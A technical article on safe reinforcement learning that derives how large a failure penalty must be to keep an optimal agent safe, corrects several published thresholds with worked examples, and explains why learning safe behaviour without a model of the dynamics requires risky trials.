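# Safety penalties, exact Q-values and the need for a model: from known dynamics to model-based safe reinforcement learning

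## Q-values, failure penalties and models of the dynamics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid outcomes that its designer considers unacceptable. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment", and names driving, healthcare and robotics as fields that need it. A simple approach is to subtract a large amount of reward whenever the agent fails. Whether this works depends on the size of the penalty and on how well the agent can predict the results of its actions.

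Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, proved that under certain assumptions a large enough penalty keeps an optimal agent safe. They added that in practice nobody can compute the optimal behaviour without knowing the dynamics, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state.

### States, actions and Q-values

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model, a reward function and a discount factor. The state contains everything about the present situation that affects what happens next; for a car, it might be position and speed. The transition model, also called the dynamics, gives the next state for each state and action or, if transitions are random, the probability of each possible next state. Thomas and colleagues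 work mainly with the deterministic case and write the model as a function T, where s′ = T(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it also favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Work on safety penalties often uses the fact that a reward of r at every step for ever adds up to r + γr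 + γ²r + …, which equals r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is therefore worth 10.

A Q-value is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. The optimal Q-function, Q∗, gives these values for the best possible policy. An agent that knew Q∗ could act optimally without planning ahead by taking the action with the highest value in each state, since each value already accounts for everything that follows. All optimal policies choose actions this way, so a proof about Q∗ is also a proof about optimal behaviour. If every safe action has a higher Q∗ value than every unsafe action in the same state, an optimal policy never takes an unsafe action when a safe one exists.

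Q∗ is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′), where s′ = T(s, a)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. Computing the second term requires the transition model T, which determines s′. If transitions are stochastic, the second term averages the discounted value over the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities, which also come from T.

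If T is known, a computer can solve the equation iteratively. It starts with any guess at Q, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to Q∗. This procedure, called dynamic programming, works well when the states and actions are few enough to fit in a table. Larger problems require a lot of computation even with a perfect model.

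### Learning with and without a model

Usually the agent does not have T, and it has to act and observe what happens. Model-free methods fit values or policies directly to the observed transitions. The best-known example, Q-learning, makes a small correction after every step from s to s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is a step size, and the bracket measures how far the current estimate is from satisfying the Bellman equation. The equation has not changed much, except that s′ is now the state the environment has just produced, so the agent needs no formula for T. This is also a drawback for safety, because the agent finds out what follows an action by taking it.

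Model-based methods first fit a transition model to the observed transitions. The agent can then plan with this model, comparing possible courses of action before it chooses one. Alternatively, it can use the model to generate data, as Thomas and colleagues do. Starting from a state it has actually visited, the agent runs the model forward for some steps and uses this imagined rollout as additional experience for updating its Q-values.

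In ordinary tasks, the appeal of a learned model is that the agent needs fewer real transitions. The theoretical support comes from a group of results known as the simulation lemma. Roughly, if the learned model is close to T, a policy's return in the model is close to its return in reality. It is harder to determine how close the model must be for safety, because a model can be accurate on average but wrong in dangerous states, such as at the edge of a cliff.

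To find out where a model may be wrong, researchers often train an ensemble, which is a group of models trained on the same data but with different random starting values and in a different order. The models tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so their disagreement is a rough sign of uncertainty.

The line between model-free and model-based methods is not sharp. Many model-free methods keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which they learn repeatedly, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) points out that this store can itself be regarded as a model of the dynamics. Most algorithms that train inside a simulator treat it as the environment and never plan with it, so they remain model-free even though the simulator is a complete model. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) likewise places dynamic programming on the same spectrum as methods that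 learn from sampled experience. One difference still matters for avoiding failures, which is that a fitted model also gives an answer, right or wrong, for actions the agent has never tried, while a replay buffer can only return transitions that have happened.

### Violations, irrecoverable states and the failure horizon

The constrained MDP is the most common way to add safety to an MDP. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent must maximise its expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit d. Many algorithms turn the limit into a penalty by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward. They raise λ while the policy's expected total cost is above d and lower it when that total is below d.

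A limit on expected cost can allow occasional accidents, as long as the average stays low enough. This is too lenient for some requirements. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, where exceeding the limit even once can cause irreversible damage. For constraints that must hold at every step, they describe a different encoding, in which any violation sends the system into an absorbing failure state, which it never leaves, with a heavy penalty.

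Thomas and colleagues use an encoding of this kind. The designer supplies a list of unsafe states, or a test for them, and entering one is a safety violation. After that, every action returns the agent to the same state with a reward of −C. With discount factor γ, this endless series of penalties has the same effect as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of the violation.

Thomas and colleagues illustrate what the list leaves out with two cars approaching a pedestrian. The agent can accelerate, brake or do neither. The first car will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes immediately, while the second still has room to stop. The first car is in an irrecoverable state, which is not itself a violation but from which every sequence of actions leads to one. A state is safe if it is neither a violation nor irrecoverable, and an action is safe if it leads to a safe state. The second car can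 stay safe only if the agent looks several steps ahead and slows down while it still has room to stop.

A designer can usually name the violations easily, such as a robot colliding hard with itself, a car driving on the wrong side of the road, or a patient's blood glucose spiking. Marking the irrecoverable states is harder because it requires knowing the dynamics, T. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. If its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it stops after 25 metres and the state is safe. On a wet road, where the brakes slow it at half that rate, it needs 50 metres, so the same position and speed are irrecoverable. The designer's list of violations is the same in both cases, and only T differs. Thomas and colleagues therefore do not ask the designer to say which states are irrecoverable.

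They do assume that failure follows soon after it becomes inevitable. The failure horizon H∗ is the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. For the braking car, it cannot exceed the time needed to stop, which is 2.5 seconds on the dry road above, or 25 steps if the agent acts ten times a second. The assumption excludes systems in which an inevitable failure may take arbitrarily long to occur. When H∗ is small, an agent with an accurate model needs to look only a short way ahead. This suits learned models, because their errors tend to build up over long predictions.

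Control theorists make the same distinction in different terms. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) starts from a failure set and defines the viability kernel as the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A system that leaves the kernel fails within a finite time. Thomas and colleagues make the stronger assumption that a single bound on this time holds for every irrecoverable state.

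Safety during learning is also distinct from the safety of the finished policy. An agent may crash a thousand times while learning a policy that never crashes, which is tolerable in a simulator but not on a road. Massiani and colleagues consider only the optimal controller, not safe learning. Thomas and colleagues want both, and this is their main reason for learning a model. In their account, model-free algorithms typically cannot use the designer's list in advance and must commit some violations before they learn to avoid them. An agent with a model can apply the list to states it has only predicted, so it may recognise a crash before it happens.

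### The cruise example

A toy problem with three states contains all of these pieces.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruise | slow | 0 | cruise |
| cruise | fast | 1 | committed |
| committed | any | 1 | crash |
| crash | any | −C | crash |

The discount factor is γ = 0.9. The designer's list contains only "crash". The state "cruise" is safe, because an agent that always chooses "slow" stays there forever. The state "committed" gives a high reward and no failure has occurred yet, but it is irrecoverable because every action leads to "crash" one step later, so H∗ = 1. Apart from the penalty C, rewards lie between 0 and 1. The penalty in "crash" repeats forever, and its discounted sum from the moment of arrival is −10C.

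The example is easier than a real task because its states fit in a table. Thomas and colleagues remark that safety is close to trivial in such cases if outcomes don't depend on chance, since trying an action once in a given state shows what it will always do there. They therefore concentrate on continuous states and actions, such as a robot's joint angles and torques, where an agent hardly ever meets the same state twice and has to generalise from similar ones.

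Anyone who can read the whole table can calculate Q∗ and see which values of C make "slow" the better choice. An agent that has never left "cruise" may know that "crash" is forbidden and how large the penalty is, but it can't tell whether "fast" is safe. That depends on two entries in the last column, the transitions from "cruise" to "committed" and from "committed" to "crash", and the agent has seen neither. Raising C does not reveal them. A penalty can make the best policy safe, but the equation that determines that policy contains T. How can an agent find the policy when the dynamics are unknown, and how many times will it crash while searching?

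## Proofs with known dynamics: how large the penalty must be

A designer who knows the transition model exactly can compute Q∗, but still has to choose the penalty C. Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient value from the task's smallest and largest rewards (r_min and r_max), the discount factor (γ) and the failure horizon (H∗). Their proof compares the best outcome that can follow an unsafe action with the worst outcome an agent has to accept after a safe one.

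### Deriving the threshold

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever while earning at least r_min per step. The value of the safe action is therefore at least r_min/(1 − γ).

An unsafe action ends in a violation whatever the agent does next. In the most favourable case, the agent earns r_max at every step and the violation comes as late as possible. If n rewards arrive before the first penalty, the value of the unsafe action is at most

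[r_max(1 − γⁿ) − Cγⁿ] / (1 − γ)

The first term in the bracket comes from the n rewards. The second comes from the endless series of penalties, which begins n steps away. The safe action has the higher value whenever this upper bound lies below r_min/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in γⁿ gives

γⁿ(C + r_max) > r_max − r_min

and therefore

C > (r_max − r_min)/γⁿ − r_max

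With such a penalty, an optimal agent that starts in a safe state never commits a violation, because each safe action leads to a state where another safe action is available. This is Lemma 3.1 of Thomas and colleagues, who set n equal to H∗.

### A missing step in the count

That choice of n is one too small and should be n = H∗ + 1. The failure horizon runs from the irrecoverable state to the violation, but the agent enters the irrecoverable state one step after it takes the unsafe action, and it also earns a reward on that step.

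The cruise example, where H∗ = 1, shows the difference. An agent that chooses "fast" collects two rewards before the penalties begin, one in "cruise" and one in "committed":

Q∗(cruise, fast) = 1 + 0.9 · 1 + 0.81 · (−10C) = 1.9 − 8.1C

Going slow forever earns 0, so safety requires C > 1.9/8.1, or about 0.235. The formula gives exactly this number with n = 2, but 0.111 with n = 1, as printed. At C = 0.15, which satisfies the printed condition, the optimal agent crashes because "fast" is worth 0.685 and "slow" only about 0.617. "Slow" is worth 0.9 times as much as "fast" because the best an agent can do after one slow step is to go fast on the next.

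One can fix the error without changing the argument, either by replacing H∗ with H∗ + 1 in the formula or by keeping the formula and counting H∗ from the unsafe action. The correction is small when γ is close to 1, since it only divides the first term by γ once more. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) repeat the error in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, where they use the same assumption and derive the same condition, with the exponent H∗, for an algorithm that learns from recorded data.

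The corresponding formula in Massiani and colleagues' *Safe Value Functions* has no such gap, because their discrete-time threshold includes a separate term for the step that leaves the viability kernel. For the cruise example, the formula gives a one-off crash penalty of 3.35, while the exact minimum is 2.35 (ten times 0.235). The formula's result is higher by 1 because it is a general bound that also allows for a reward in the failure state, which the cruise agent does not get.

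### Growth with the failure horizon

The threshold grows exponentially with the failure horizon because γⁿ is in the denominator. The following values are for γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1.

| Failure horizon H∗ | Printed threshold for C | Corrected threshold for C | Equivalent one-off penalty (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 30 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 67 |
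| 100 | 1.73 | 1.76 | 176 |
| 500 | 151 | 153 | 15,300 |

An agent that earned the maximum reward at every step forever would have a return of 100. If a failure comes 500 steps after it became inevitable, discounting shrinks the penalty to less than one per cent of its nominal size, so a one-off penalty must be about 150 times that maximum return.

The rows for 25 and 50 steps correspond to the braking car on the dry and the wet road, so the sufficient penalty more than doubles when the road is wet. The dynamics thus affect the choice of C too, through H∗, as does the rate of decisions. If the agent acts a hundred times per second instead of ten, the dry-road horizon becomes 250 steps and the threshold rises from 0.30 to about 11.5, unless the designer also moves γ closer to 1.

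A designer does not need the exact horizon, since any upper limit on H∗ gives a sufficient penalty. But in some systems H∗ has no upper limit. For example, suppose a state x grows by 10 per cent at each step, the controller can subtract at most 1, and failure occurs at x = 20. The controller can hold the state at 10 but not above it. From 10.1, failure takes up to 49 steps, and from 10.001 it takes up to 97. As the starting state gets closer to 10, the agent can delay failure for longer, without limit. If rewards are higher just above 10, then for any finite penalty C the agent could exceed 10 by so little that discounting makes the penalty negligible. Massiani and colleagues observe that H∗ generally has no upper limit in continuous-time models with smooth dynamics. They add that such models are often wrong about this, because real systems near the point where failure becomes unavoidable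 tend to fail sooner than the equations predict.

### Penalties above the minimum

Massiani and colleagues prove a broader result than Lemma 3.1. If a single bound on the time to failure holds for every irrecoverable state, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller is safe and also optimal for the original task with safety as a strict constraint. Raising the penalty further preserves both properties because a safe controller never incurs it, so its return does not depend on the penalty's size. In the cruise example, "slow" is worth 0 at C = 0.3 and at C = 3,000, while the value of "fast" falls as C grows.

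Massiani and colleagues' formula for the threshold contains the longest time to failure, the largest reward available in irrecoverable states and the lowest value that the best safe controller attains in the viability kernel. All three depend on the dynamics, and they acknowledge that computing the minimum penalty is often impossible. They therefore present the formula mainly as a guide to designing rewards, and illustrate it with two systems.

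The first is a robot that drives along a shelf. It receives a reward of −1 per unit of time on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and if it drives off the edge it receives a reward of 1 per unit of time while it falls. The formula gives the exact minimum penalty in this case. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discount that shrinks rewards by a factor of e per unit of time, the minimum is about 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit and about 295 for a fall lasting 5 units. A designer who can detect when the robot leaves the shelf should penalise that event instead of the impact, because the penalty then arrives before discounting has weakened it.

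The second is a simplified satellite with a radial thruster, which fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues solved it on a grid of 401 by 301 states with γ = 0.6, and found that the necessary penalty depended heavily on the reward function. When the only reward was for reaching the equilibrium orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance regardless of its speed, some trajectories that were bound to fail passed through the rewarded band, and the necessary penalty rose to 111, compared with a reward of 1 per step. A third reward function, which punished high speed and thrust, required a penalty of 136.

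With the task reward set to zero, the penalised values also show which states are irrecoverable, because those states have negative values and every safe state has a value of zero. This would supply the part of the safety specification that the designer could not write down, but Massiani and colleagues computed the values by dynamic programming with a complete model of the satellite.

In theory, an enormous penalty also preserves the optimum, but Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice it can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned. Their proof also relies on the values of safe states being independent of the values of unsafe ones. A neural network shares parameters between all states, so a huge negative value for unsafe states can distort the estimates for safe ones. They leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case. Thomas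 and colleagues found a related trade-off between safety and speed of learning when they varied the penalty C in simulation.

### Policies that keep some randomness

Lemma 3.1 concerns an agent that always takes the best action. But the practical algorithm of Thomas and colleagues builds on soft actor-critic, a widely used method that also rewards the agent for the randomness, or entropy, of its choices. A coefficient α, called the temperature, scales this bonus. The optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is a Q-value that includes future entropy bonuses, so every action has a positive probability, including the unsafe ones.

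No finite penalty can therefore make the whole policy safe, as Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show in *Viability of Future Actions*. They prove two weaker properties for deterministic dynamics with finitely many states and actions. For any δ > 0, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action in a safe state at or below δ. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action is always safe, so an agent that always takes that action after training avoids failure.

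In the cruise example, suppose α = 0.1, with two actions in each state and no entropy bonus after a crash. At C = 0.3, well above the deterministic threshold of 0.235, the optimal policy still chooses "fast" with a probability of about 0.9 per cent at each step, or about 58 per cent at least once in a hundred steps. At C = 1, the probability per step falls below 10⁻²⁶. A large enough margin above the threshold can thus remove nearly all of the risk, but the margin needed depends on α. On a small grid with a cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that raising the temperature eventually overcame any fixed penalty.

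The entropy bonus also has a safety advantage. It tends to keep an agent away from cliffs, because fewer actions are safe there and the agent can collect less entropy. In simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, Massiani and colleagues trained agents without disturbances and then added random noise to their actions. Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood more noise when they followed their most likely action, but they performed the task less well, and some of the hopping robots learned to stand still.

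### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a penalty that works for every task in a given environment, even when transitions are random. They do not discount rewards, and their episodes end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. They define a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that minimum is above zero.

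Two properties of the environment determine their penalty. The diameter D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability, here κ, measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe ending. For each pair of policies one takes the largest difference over all starting states, and κ is the smallest such value over all pairs. Read literally, this definition makes κ zero as soon as two routes are equally safe, so the comparison has to leave out pairs of policies with the same risk. The Minmax penalty is the reward

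min{ r_min, (r_min − r_max) · D/κ }

for entering an unsafe state. The second term follows from a simple comparison. With a reward range that includes zero, a reckless policy can earn at most about D(r_max − r_min) more from the task than a safe one. If it raises the probability of an unsafe ending by only κ, the agent expects to pay only a fraction κ of the penalty for that choice. The penalty must then be 1/κ times as large as the possible gain.

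In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' smallest example, the goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and each step gives a reward of −1. Without an extra penalty, the optimal agent walks into the unsafe state because that ends the episode sooner. The environment has D = 2 and, without noise, κ = 1, so the Minmax penalty is −2, and the optimal agent goes to the goal if the reward for the unsafe state is below −2. As the noise increases, actions have less influence on where the agent ends up. At a noise level of one half they have none, so κ is zero and no penalty can improve safety.

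Nangue Tasse and colleagues state in their theorem that any reward below the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy safe for every task, and that any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task. The second claim is too strong, because a milder penalty fails for some tasks but not all. For example, there might be one state with two actions, where the first leads to a goal with reward 0, the second leads to an unsafe state, and the permitted rewards run from −1 to 0. The Minmax penalty is −1, yet a reward of −0.5 for the unsafe state already makes the goal the better choice. The satellite that needed only a very small penalty is another example.

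Both D and κ depend on the transition probabilities, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that computing them would be impractical in large problems even with known dynamics. They propose an estimate that needs no model. The agent records the lowest and highest state values its learning algorithm has produced so far and uses the difference as the penalty, unless the lowest reward observed is worse. This sets κ to 1, which they justify for deterministic environments with a reachable goal. In random environments they rely on feedback, because each accidental failure lowers the value estimates and so increases the penalty.

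Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the estimate in three simulated settings. In a grid world with lava, a random action replaced the agent's chosen one a quarter of the time. Fixed penalties that were too small produced unsafe policies, and very large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty gave a reasonable balance. The learned penalty grew when they increased the noise, but failures still became more frequent because the agent started next to the lava. In a harder task, a simulated robot drove to a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode. Over ten runs, they compared the standard model-free algorithm TRPO, with and without the learned penalty, and two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of zero. Adding the learned penalty to TRPO sharply reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns. TRPO alone and the two constrained algorithms kept relatively high failure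 rates. In the last setting, which had a single large obstacle, added noise had little effect on failures over five runs.

These results support using the estimate instead of tuning a penalty by hand. The theorem's guarantee does not extend to the tests, because it covers the exact penalty and an optimal policy, while the tests used an estimated penalty and an approximation of an optimal policy. The agent can also still fail during learning, since the penalty starts at zero and the agent applies it only on entering an unsafe state. A later paper by the same group, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, presents the same idea as an addition to any reinforcement learning algorithm, with no new settings to tune.

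### When some risk remains

Lemma 3.1 and the threshold of Massiani and colleagues both depend on a safe agent never incurring the penalty. If even a good policy sometimes fails, a larger penalty lowers that policy's value too, and the comparison between safe and unsafe actions becomes less clear.

One such case is a task in which the designer permits a small risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example with a single decision. One action keeps the system safe and earns nothing, and the other earns 1 and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk must not exceed 0.01. If θ is the probability of the failing action, both the expected reward and the risk equal 0.1θ, so the best permitted choice is θ = 0.1. Now replace the limit by a one-off penalty P. The agent maximises

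0.1θ(1 − 0.1P)

For P below 10 the best choice is θ = 1, and for P above 10 it is θ = 0. At P = 10 the expression is zero for every θ, so an agent that always fails scores the same as one that respects the limit. No penalty makes θ = 0.1 the only best choice, because a penalised problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while the best policy under a risk limit may have to randomise. A constrained algorithm can therefore find the correct penalty and still return an unsafe policy. A limit of zero avoids this problem, because the agent then solves an ordinary task inside the viability kernel.

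Sometimes no policy can satisfy the constraint. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason under a worst-case limit on cost, considers a penalty that grows without bound. If the optimal policy's value stays finite in the limit, its probability of entering the penalised region must be zero, which requires at least one policy that satisfies the constraint. Otherwise every policy's value falls without bound, and the penalty no longer distinguishes between them. The paper therefore sets the cost limit from costs that an existing model already achieves when it answers correctly, so that a feasible policy exists.

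Massiani and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that their result extends to systems with random disturbances if one replaces the viability kernel with the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure under every possible disturbance. If this set is empty, they expect penalties to make the controller worse at its task.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues attempt an explicit extension to random transitions. They call an action p-safe if the best policy afterwards keeps the probability of ever reaching a violation below p, and p-irrecoverable otherwise. They assume that after a p-irrecoverable action, a violation follows within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does, and they note that q cannot exceed p. They count H from the action itself, which avoids the earlier counting error.

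The proof again compares two bounds. After the irrecoverable action, the agent fails with probability at least q within H steps and otherwise earns r_max forever. After the safe action, it may fail at once with probability p and otherwise earns r_min forever. The safe action is certain to have the higher value if

C(qγᴴ − p) > r_max(1 − qγᴴ) − (1 − p)r_min

Thomas and colleagues then divide by qγᴴ − p to obtain a lower limit on C. But q is at most p and γᴴ is less than 1, so this factor is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. With rewards between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is positive, so no positive C satisfies the condition. For p = q = 0.1, H = 10 and γ = 0.99, the printed rule allows any C above 1.24. But at C = 2 the left-hand side is −0.02 and the right-hand side is 0.91, and increasing C widens the gap.

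Better algebra alone would not prove the result, because the claim can be false. Suppose one action causes a violation on the next step with probability 9 per cent, and another causes one after 20 steps with probability 10 per cent. There are no other risks, and all task rewards are zero. With p = 0.1, the first action is safe and the second is irrecoverable. At γ = 0.99, the discounted probability of failure is 0.089 for the first and 0.082 for the second. The agent prefers the second action for every positive C, because discounting reduces the expected penalty for the later failure by more than the extra percentage point increases it.

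The argument works again if a large enough gap in risk separates the two kinds of action. Let every safe action carry a total risk of at most p₁, and let every unsafe action lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. If qγᴴ is greater than p₁, the division is legitimate and the condition becomes

C > [r_max(1 − qγᴴ) − (1 − p₁)r_min] / (qγᴴ − p₁)

With p₁ = 0 and q = 1, this reduces to the deterministic threshold. Suppose H = 10, γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and unsafe actions carry a risk of at least 20 per cent. If safe actions carry a risk of up to 1 per cent, the threshold for C is about 4.8. If they may carry a risk of 15 per cent, it rises to about 27. At 19 per cent, the denominator is negative and the bound gives no sufficient penalty. The gap plays the same role as κ in the Minmax penalty, but discounting can close it. A designer needs to know the transition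 probabilities to determine whether the gap exists.

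## Proofs about learning from samples: what cannot be known without trying

As Thomas and colleagues point out, computing Q∗ requires the transition model, because the Bellman equation uses the next state for every action, including actions a sensible agent would avoid. One missing transition also affects other Q-values. In the cruise example, the value of "slow" is 0.9 times the value of being in "cruise", which is the larger of the values of "slow" and "fast", so someone who doesn't know where "fast" leads cannot work out the value of "slow" either.

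Q-learning can still estimate Q∗ from samples, the transitions the agent observes. The estimates approach Q∗ with enough samples of every state-action pair, but the agent also needs information about the dangerous transitions to stay safe.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the penalty is C = 0.3, which is above the exact threshold for the cruise example. In world A, "committed" leads to "crash", as before. World B has the same rewards and the same list of violations, but "committed" leads back to "cruise", so an agent that always goes fast earns 1 at every step.

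| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| State after "committed" | crash | cruise |
| Q∗(cruise, fast) | −0.53 | 10 |
| Q∗(cruise, slow) | 0 | 9 |
| Best action in "cruise" | slow | fast |

An agent that has only ever gone slow has the same record in both worlds, a series of zero rewards and returns to "cruise". Its rule for choosing the next action therefore gives the same output in both, or the same probabilities if the rule is random. This means the probability p that the agent ever goes fast is the same in both worlds. The agent crashes with probability p in world A and earns nothing, out of a possible 10, with probability 1 − p in world B. These probabilities sum to 1, so no learning algorithm can make both small.

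An agent can't find out which world it is in by trying "fast" for a single step. The action leads to "committed" in both worlds, and they differ only in what happens next. By then, an agent in world A can no longer avoid the crash.

A larger penalty does not help the agent tell the worlds apart either, but it changes how much risk the agent should accept. Going slow forever is worth 0 in both worlds. If the agent believes that world A has probability w, trying "fast" is worthwhile when 10(1 − w) is greater than w(8.1C − 1.9). This means w must be below about 95 per cent when C = 0.3, and below about 4 per cent when C = 30. If the agent is in world B and never tries "fast", it misses all the reward it could have earned.

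The missing fact has to come from a trial, from prior knowledge or from outside help.

### What Q-learning has to visit

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the standard model-free method converges to Q∗ with probability 1 if the states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, and the agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often. The step sizes for each pair must also add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move any distance from its starting value, while their squares add up to a finite number, so that random fluctuations average out.

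"Every state-action pair" includes the unsafe ones. In world A, the theorem requires the agent to go fast in "cruise" infinitely many times. No action leads out of "crash", so someone must also reset the agent after each crash. An agent that skips the unsafe pairs keeps its initial guesses for them, and these guesses affect its other estimates.

For example, suppose an agent in "cruise" always goes slow. If its initial guess for "fast" is 10, its estimate for "slow" settles at 9, and both numbers are correct in world B. If the guess is −0.53, the estimate settles at 0, and both numbers are correct in world A. The agent can update forever without finding any evidence for one guess over the other. A safety critic trained only on safe experience has the same problem.

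### Counting the mistakes

Avoiding failure requires much less than exact Q-values. Suppose the problem is finite and deterministic, every run starts in a safe state, and the agent records all transitions. The agent marks a state-action pair as unsafe if it led to a violation or to a state where every action is already marked. It takes a marked action only when no unmarked one is available.

Each crash then adds at least one mark. If the last action before the crash had no mark, it gets one. If it already had one, the agent had run out of unmarked actions, and the mark goes to the action that first brought it into a state where every action was marked. Safe pairs never get marks, so there are at most as many crashes as unsafe pairs, and in this sense safety is close to trivial in a deterministic table.

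The number can still be large when failures come late. If "committed" has two actions, the agent crashes once after each before it can mark "fast" as unsafe. Now suppose an irrecoverable state has two actions, each leading to a different state with two more, and so on for ten steps until the violation. There are 1,024 routes to failure, and an agent without a model may have to crash on all of them to rule out every escape. With an accurate model, it could check them without crashing.

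When transitions are random, one trial may not be enough to expose an unsafe action. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) begins with a set of machines, some of which cause damage with an unknown probability μ at each use. The agent discards a machine the first time it causes damage, so it never discards a safe machine, and each unsafe one causes damage at most once. It uses an unsafe machine 1/μ times on average, which means once if the machine always causes damage and about a thousand times if it causes damage once in a thousand uses.

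Castellano and colleagues extend the idea to MDPs with a barrier function, which is minus infinity for a state-action pair if damage has a positive probability whatever the agent does afterwards, and 0 otherwise. The barrier function satisfies its own Bellman equation, which contains no task rewards, so the agent can learn it separately from the task. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a random pair that it has not yet ruled out and observes one transition. The expected number of draws before it has found every unsafe pair is at most

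(L + 1) · (SA/ρ) · log(SA + 1)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is a lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities, and L is the longest delay before an unsafe action can show its damage. With 100 states, four actions, ρ = 0.1 and L = 10, the bound is about 264,000 draws. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose. The same number bounds the expected count of unsafe draws, for the simple reason that these cannot outnumber all draws.

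The formula includes neither the discount factor nor a desired accuracy, because the agent only has to detect unsafe pairs, not estimate their values. But the result requires a finite problem, the ability to sample any pair at will, and a positive ρ. An agent that does not know ρ cannot tell when it has finished. A transition with a probability of one in a thousand has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in 3,000 trials. The agent also has to experience the damage it learns from, and Castellano and colleagues call unsafe events during model-free training "unavoidable".

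Certainty does not require the whole transition model. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, let the designer set a budget of damaging events that no run may exceed with positive probability. The smallest sufficient budget k∗ for a state-action pair satisfies

k∗(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k∗(s′, a′) ]

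where d is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The recursion uses the list of possible next states and possible damage, but not their probabilities. Starting from zero and applying it repeatedly gives k∗ when the true transition model is available, and Castellano and colleagues also bound the number of samples needed to learn k∗ from an approximate one. The rare transitions that matter most for the list are also the ones that samples are least likely to contain.

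None of these counts applies to continuous states without further assumptions, because any finite record is consistent with an environment where a crash occurs at the next new state.

### How many samples, if trials are free

Most theorems about how many samples learning requires assume that sampling is safe. The agent has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses, so sampling "fast" is no more dangerous than sampling "slow".

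In this setting, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analysed the most direct model-based method. It draws the same number of samples n for each of the N state-action pairs, takes the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and solves the resulting problem by iterating the Bellman equation. With rewards between 0 and 1, a total of order

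N log(N/δ) / [(1 − γ)³ ε²]

samples is enough to bring every Q-value within ε of Q∗ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The number of samples needed grows as the third power of β = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. A simpler argument gives the fourth power. The observed frequencies misjudge the average value of the next state by about β/√n, and if this error adds up over β steps, the total is β²/√n. Azar and colleagues improve on this by using the fact that the variance of the whole return is at most β², so the one-step errors cannot all be as large as the simpler argument allows. The total error is then about β^1.5/√n, and setting it equal to ε gives n of order β³/ε².

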